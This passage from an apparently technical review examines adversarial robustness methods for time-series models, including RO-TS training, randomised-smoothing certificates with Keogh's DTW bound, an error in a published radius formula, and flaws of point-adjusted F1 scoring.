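$$k(x,z) = \sum_{P} e^{-dist_P(x,z)/\nu}, \qquad D(x,z) = -\nu \log k(x,z).$$

This is the formula for Soft-DTW with $\nu$ in place of $\beta$, so here too the series closest to $x$ is usually not $x$ itself. RO-TS omits the step that *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* (2024) uses to avoid this problem, which is to divide $k(x,z)$ by $\sqrt{k(x,x)\,k(z,z)}$ so that the similarity of every series to itself is exactly 1.

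The gradient of $\log k$ has $k$ in its denominator, and computing $k$ exactly requires filling in the whole alignment table at every training step. RO-TS instead samples some alignments at random and keeps a running average of their contributions. Belkhouja and colleagues prove that this converges, but the proof assumes that neither the attacker nor the network can get stuck at a solution that is only locally best, which isn't guaranteed for ordinary neural networks.

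They report sampling 15% of all alignments. This can't be literally true, because even two series from RacketSports, which has the shortest series in the study at 30 time steps, have about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ alignments. The 15% presumably refers to some smaller pool.

They describe nine datasets and test with FGSM, PGD and random Gaussian noise. In most cases, RO-TS kept its accuracy better than adversarial training with FGSM or PGD, and better than stability training. The most useful comparison is with a version of RO-TS that differs only in using Euclidean distance. That version did significantly worse on ECG5000, ERing and RacketSports, and about as well on SyntheticControl and ArticularyWR.

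This is better evidence for an alignment-based distance than the maps of class clusters, because it measures the distance's effect on a trained network. But the same $\lambda$ can permit changes of very different sizes under the two distances, so the advantage might come from stronger training attacks. Also, none of the test attacks deliberately shifts events in time. These experiments therefore only show protection against changes of the ordinary kind, though RO-TS may well protect against DTW-limited changes too.

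### How noise gives a guaranteed Euclidean distance

Liu and colleagues wanted a guarantee that holds against every attack, including ones not yet invented. Their method applies to anomaly detectors, which give each window of a signal a score $f(x)$ and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. An attacker may want to hide a real anomaly or set off a false alarm.

The defence makes 1,000 copies of the window, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value, scores each copy and compares the median score with $\gamma$. Liu and colleagues use the median because anomaly scores have no upper limit, so a few very large ones could dominate an average. The method works with any existing detector and needs no retraining, but every decision takes 1,000 evaluations instead of one.

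If an attacker moves the window by a small Euclidean distance $r$, the noisy copies of the original and of the altered window still overlap heavily. This limits how far the median can move. The median score of the altered window must lie between two percentiles of the original's scores,

$$\Phi(-r/\sigma) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi(r/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.5$, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If 84% of the noisy copies of a normal window score below the threshold, then no change of Euclidean size 0.5 or less can trigger an alarm.

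The defender has to estimate the percentiles from the 1,000 copies, so the guarantee holds with a stated confidence, here 99.9%. The number of copies also limits the certified radius $r$. Even if all 1,000 fall on the same side of the threshold, the defender can only make a claim about the 99.3rd percentile, which is 2.46 standard deviations from the median. So $r$ can't exceed $2.46\sigma$, or 1.23 at the default $\sigma = 0.5$.

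### How the Keogh envelope converts it to DTW

A Euclidean guarantee doesn't cover a delayed spike, so Liu and colleagues bridge the gap with Keogh's lower bound on DTW.

The highest and lowest original samples that a warping window of $w$ steps allows DTW to match with an altered sample $z_i$ are

$$U_i = \max(x_{i-w}, \dots, x_{i+w}), \qquad L_i = \min(x_{i-w}, \dots, x_{i+w}),$$

and the band between them is the Keogh envelope. If $z_i$ lies 0.3 above $U_i$, it must differ by at least 0.3 from whatever sample it matches. Squaring these excesses, adding them up and taking the root therefore gives a number that the DTW distance can't be less than.

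A change that stays inside the envelope adds nothing to this lower bound. The signal can move by at most $\Delta_i$ at step $i$ without leaving the envelope, where $\Delta_i$ is the larger of $U_i - x_i$ and $x_i - L_i$. As before, $R = \sqrt{\sum_i \Delta_i^2}$ and $M$ is the largest $\Delta_i$. An attacker can therefore move the signal by a Euclidean distance of $R$ while Keogh's bound stays at zero. This is why nothing is certified unless $r$ is greater than $R$.

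This condition is hard to meet. For the six-sample series with a spike of height 3 and $w = 1$, the values of $\Delta$ are $(0,3,3,3,0,0)$ and $R$ is 5.2. To raise $r$ to 5.2 with 1,000 copies, the defender would need noise with a standard deviation of at least 2.1, which would nearly hide the spike.

Smooth signals can also fail to get a certificate. With the default settings of Liu and colleagues, a 50-step input and $w = 4$, a sine wave of height 1 with 100 samples per period has an $R$ of about 1.3. This is just above the cap of 1.23, so the sine wave gets no certificate at $\sigma = 0.5$.

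More channels make it harder still, because $R$ adds up the room in all of them. The spacecraft telemetry dataset SMAP has 25 channels, so a 50-step input holds 1,250 values. To keep $R$ below 1.23, the typical (root mean square) $\Delta$ must be under 0.035. Liu and colleagues still certify about half of the SMAP inputs, so those inputs must be nearly flat in most channels. They attribute the weaker results on SMAP to its many channels and greater variance.

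### The published formula is too generous

For $r > R$, Liu and colleagues give the certified DTW radius as

$$e = \sqrt{M^2 + r^2 - R^2} - M.$$

As shown earlier, this overstates the safe distance, which is $r - R$. Their definition of $e$ as the smallest value of Keogh's bound among all signals more than $r$ from the original in Euclidean distance leads to the same correction. The appendix, however, considers only signals that leave the envelope at a single step.

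A series with two time steps is enough to show the problem. Let $\Delta = (1,1)$ and $r = 2$, so that $R = \sqrt{2}$ and $M = 1$.

| Change at each step | Euclidean distance | Excess outside the envelope | Keogh's bound (root of summed squares) | Plain sum of the excesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.73 | 2 | 0 and 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1.41 and 1.41 | 2 | 0.41 and 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The formula gives the 0.73 in the first row, but spreading the change evenly lowers the bound to 0.59, which is $r - R$. In general, the bound is lowest when the excess at each step is proportional to $\Delta_i$, and this minimum is always $r - R$. The two formulas agree only if a single $\Delta_i$ is non-zero.

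The last column suggests where the mistake came from. If Keogh's bound were a plain sum of the excesses, concentrating the change at one step would make the bound smallest, and the published formula would be right. The appendix describes the bound this way, as "the sum of deviations outside the envelope". The formula would then need only one more assumption, that DTW adds up absolute differences and takes no square root. But the main text defines both DTW and Keogh's bound with squares, and presents the formula for that case.

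I don't think this invalidates the method, because the formula is easy to correct. The published and corrected formulas are both positive exactly when $r > R$, so the correction shrinks the radii but doesn't change the share of inputs with a certificate. The corrected radius is always at least $M/R$ times the published one, and is close to that for very small radii. With 50 time steps, $M/R$ can be as low as 0.14, when all the $\Delta_i$ are equal. A published radius of 0.10 could therefore correspond to a corrected radius anywhere from about 0.014 to 0.10, depending on the signal.

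Liu and colleagues offer a second formula for other norms and call it conservative, but it is worse. It replaces $R$ with the radius of the largest ball around the signal that fits inside the envelope. That radius is always zero, because the highest sample of any signal touches the top of the envelope, so the formula returns $r$. If the formula were correct, every Euclidean guarantee would also be a DTW guarantee of the same size, but a delayed spike is a counterexample.

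### How much does the certificate cover?

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors, COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS, on eight datasets. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the mean published radius ranged from 0.011 to 0.351. Both extremes come from UCR-1, with TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS. UCR-1 has a single channel, so without warping, an attacker could raise all 50 samples by 0.05 within a radius of 0.351, but by less than 0.002 within a radius of 0.011.

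Some of the published radii can't be right under the stated settings. DeepSVDDTS has maximum radii of 2.24, 2.32 and 2.35 on three datasets, but no DTW radius can exceed $r$, which is at most 1.23. Reaching 2.35 at $\sigma = 0.5$ would take about five million noisy copies per decision. Three of the five maxima that Liu and colleagues list for $\sigma = 0.1$ also exceed that setting's cap of 0.25. Either those runs used different settings or the calculation contains an error.

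Raising $\sigma$ extends the guarantee but eventually harms detection. For COUTA on UCR-1, raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 2 increased the mean radius from 0.023 to 0.541 but lowered the F1 score, a measure of detection explained below, from 0.871 to 0.821. On SMD, a set of server readings, the F1 score rose from 0.504 to 0.673 at $\sigma = 1$, then fell to 0.315 at $\sigma = 2$.

A certificate also guarantees only that the decision stays the same, not that it is correct. On a dataset of credit-card fraud, COUTA had a certified radius for 99.86% of inputs, and the mean radius of 0.232 was its largest on any dataset, but its F1 score was 0.003. A detector that hardly ever catches fraud is easy to certify because an attacker can't easily change its decisions.

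For this reason, Liu and colleagues also report a certified F1 score, which counts a detected anomaly only if no attack within the budget could hide it. On SMAP with $\sigma = 1$, COUTA's certified F1 score was about 0.5 at a DTW budget of 0.2. This score is more meaningful than the share of certified inputs, but it also depends on the formula for $e$.

The guarantee covers only warping within the window. SMD has about one reading per minute, so the default $w = 4$ covers shifts of up to four minutes. If an attacker delays an event by five minutes, the DTW distance without a window may be close to zero, but the guarantee doesn't apply. DTW-AR has no window, so even its small changes can fall outside the guarantee.

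### Performance under attack

Liu and colleagues also attacked COUTA with DTW-AR on four datasets, with a DTW budget of 1.0. They compared their defence with an earlier certified defence based on Euclidean distance. These are the F1 scores:

| Dataset | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Euclidean certificate, attacked | DTW certificate, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
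| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| NIPS-TS-WATER | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The DTW-certified defence did best on all four attacked datasets, but these scores were measured against one attack, and the certificate doesn't guarantee any of them. The largest certified radius on these datasets at $\sigma = 0.5$ is 0.534, so no input has a guarantee at the attack's budget, a distance of 1.0. The text describes this budget as larger than COUTA's "average certified radius of 0.5", which doesn't match the tabulated means of 0.022 to 0.232. The 0.5 may be a mix-up with $\sigma$.

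The advantage also probably has nothing to do with DTW. The Keogh envelope is used only after the detector has made its decision, to calculate how far the guarantee extends. Deleting that step would leave every score in the last column unchanged, and the same median-smoothed detector could have a Euclidean or a DTW certificate. The two defences differ in their smoothing. Liu and colleagues use the median and remove some of the noise before scoring, while standard randomised smoothing uses averages or votes. The experiment supports only the claim that their way of smoothing works better, not their conclusion that guarantees aligned with DTW are essential for defence.

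A fair test would run the same smoothed detector with and without the denoising step. It would also let the attacker use gradients averaged over the noise, because an attack that ignores the noise makes any smoothed model seem more robust than it is.

### Why point-adjusted F1 makes detectors look better

The F1 score combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of anomalous time steps that the detector finds:

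$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Liu and colleagues use the point-adjusted version, a common choice in this field. If the detector flags even one time step in a continuous anomalous stretch, point adjustment counts the whole stretch as found. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the reasoning, which is that one correct alarm is enough for a human operator to look at the segment and identify the whole anomaly.

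But long anomalies are easy to hit by chance. The UCR-1 test data has 44,795 time steps, of which about 618 are anomalous. Suppose these form a single stretch, and a detector flags each step at random with a probability of 0.5%. It has a 95% chance of hitting the stretch at least once, and it raises about 221 false alarms. If it hits the stretch, its point-adjusted F1 score is about 0.85, which is higher than the Euclidean defence's 0.761 and not far below the DTW-certified defence's 0.948. Without the adjustment, the random detector would score below 0.01.

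This is a known problem. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which random scores beat the leading detectors on most benchmarks with point adjustment but came last without it. The measure also does not account for how early a detector flags an anomaly. In an example from *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025), a detector that flags the first three steps of an anomaly gets the same recall as one that flags three later steps.

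A stricter variant makes the adjustment only if the detector has found more than a set percentage of the stretch. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested this variant and other replacements on six benchmarks, including SMD and MSL. A single random run did not easily inflate any of them. When Lyu reported only the best of many random runs, measures based on the ROC curve rose steeply, while those based on precision and recall barely changed on most benchmarks.

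Liu and colleagues do report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random anomalous step scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5. On UCR-1 under attack, it is 0.846 without a defence, 0.893 with the Euclidean defence and 0.998 with theirs. The order is the same on the other three datasets. If they calculated it without point adjustment, the improvement is probably real, but the attack damaged the undefended detector much less than an F1 score of 0.084 suggests. The detector still usually scored anomalous steps above normal ones, and a different alarm threshold might have recovered some of the lost performance.

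### Certificates for classifiers

Nobody appears to have published a DTW certificate for a time-series classifier, and Liu and colleagues leave it to future work. But the step from $r$ to $r - R$ requires only a Euclidean guarantee, whatever the type of model, and such guarantees exist for classifiers.

A smoothed classifier outputs the class that wins most often among the noisy copies. If the winning class has a probability of at least $p_A > 0.5$, no change within a Euclidean radius of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ can alter the output. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) increases this radius by combining several predictions to raise $p_A$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16. A signal with $R = 0.4$ would then have a certified DTW radius of $1.16 - 0.4 = 0.76$, and the sine wave above, with $R$ of about 1.3,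 would have none. The classifiers used in this research could readily be given such a certificate, though it probably wouldn't cover many signals with sharp peaks.

Two other certificates for time series use alternatives to both Euclidean distance and DTW. *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features* bases its guarantee on statistical features of the signal. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts a certificate from images that uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats a signal as piles of material and measures how much must move and how far. Under this distance, moving a spike by two steps is twice as large a change as moving it by one, whereas DTW can ignore the delay and Euclidean distance exaggerates a short one.

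Another option is to remove the warping before the signal reaches the model. *Warping Resilient Robust Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series* describes a detector with a module that first aligns distorted signals. This doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker could target the alignment module itself. Alignment could also remove timing information that the model needs. For example, a module that evens out the intervals between heartbeats would protect a classifier from an attacker who makes a regular rhythm look irregular, but it would also hide a real arrhythmia.
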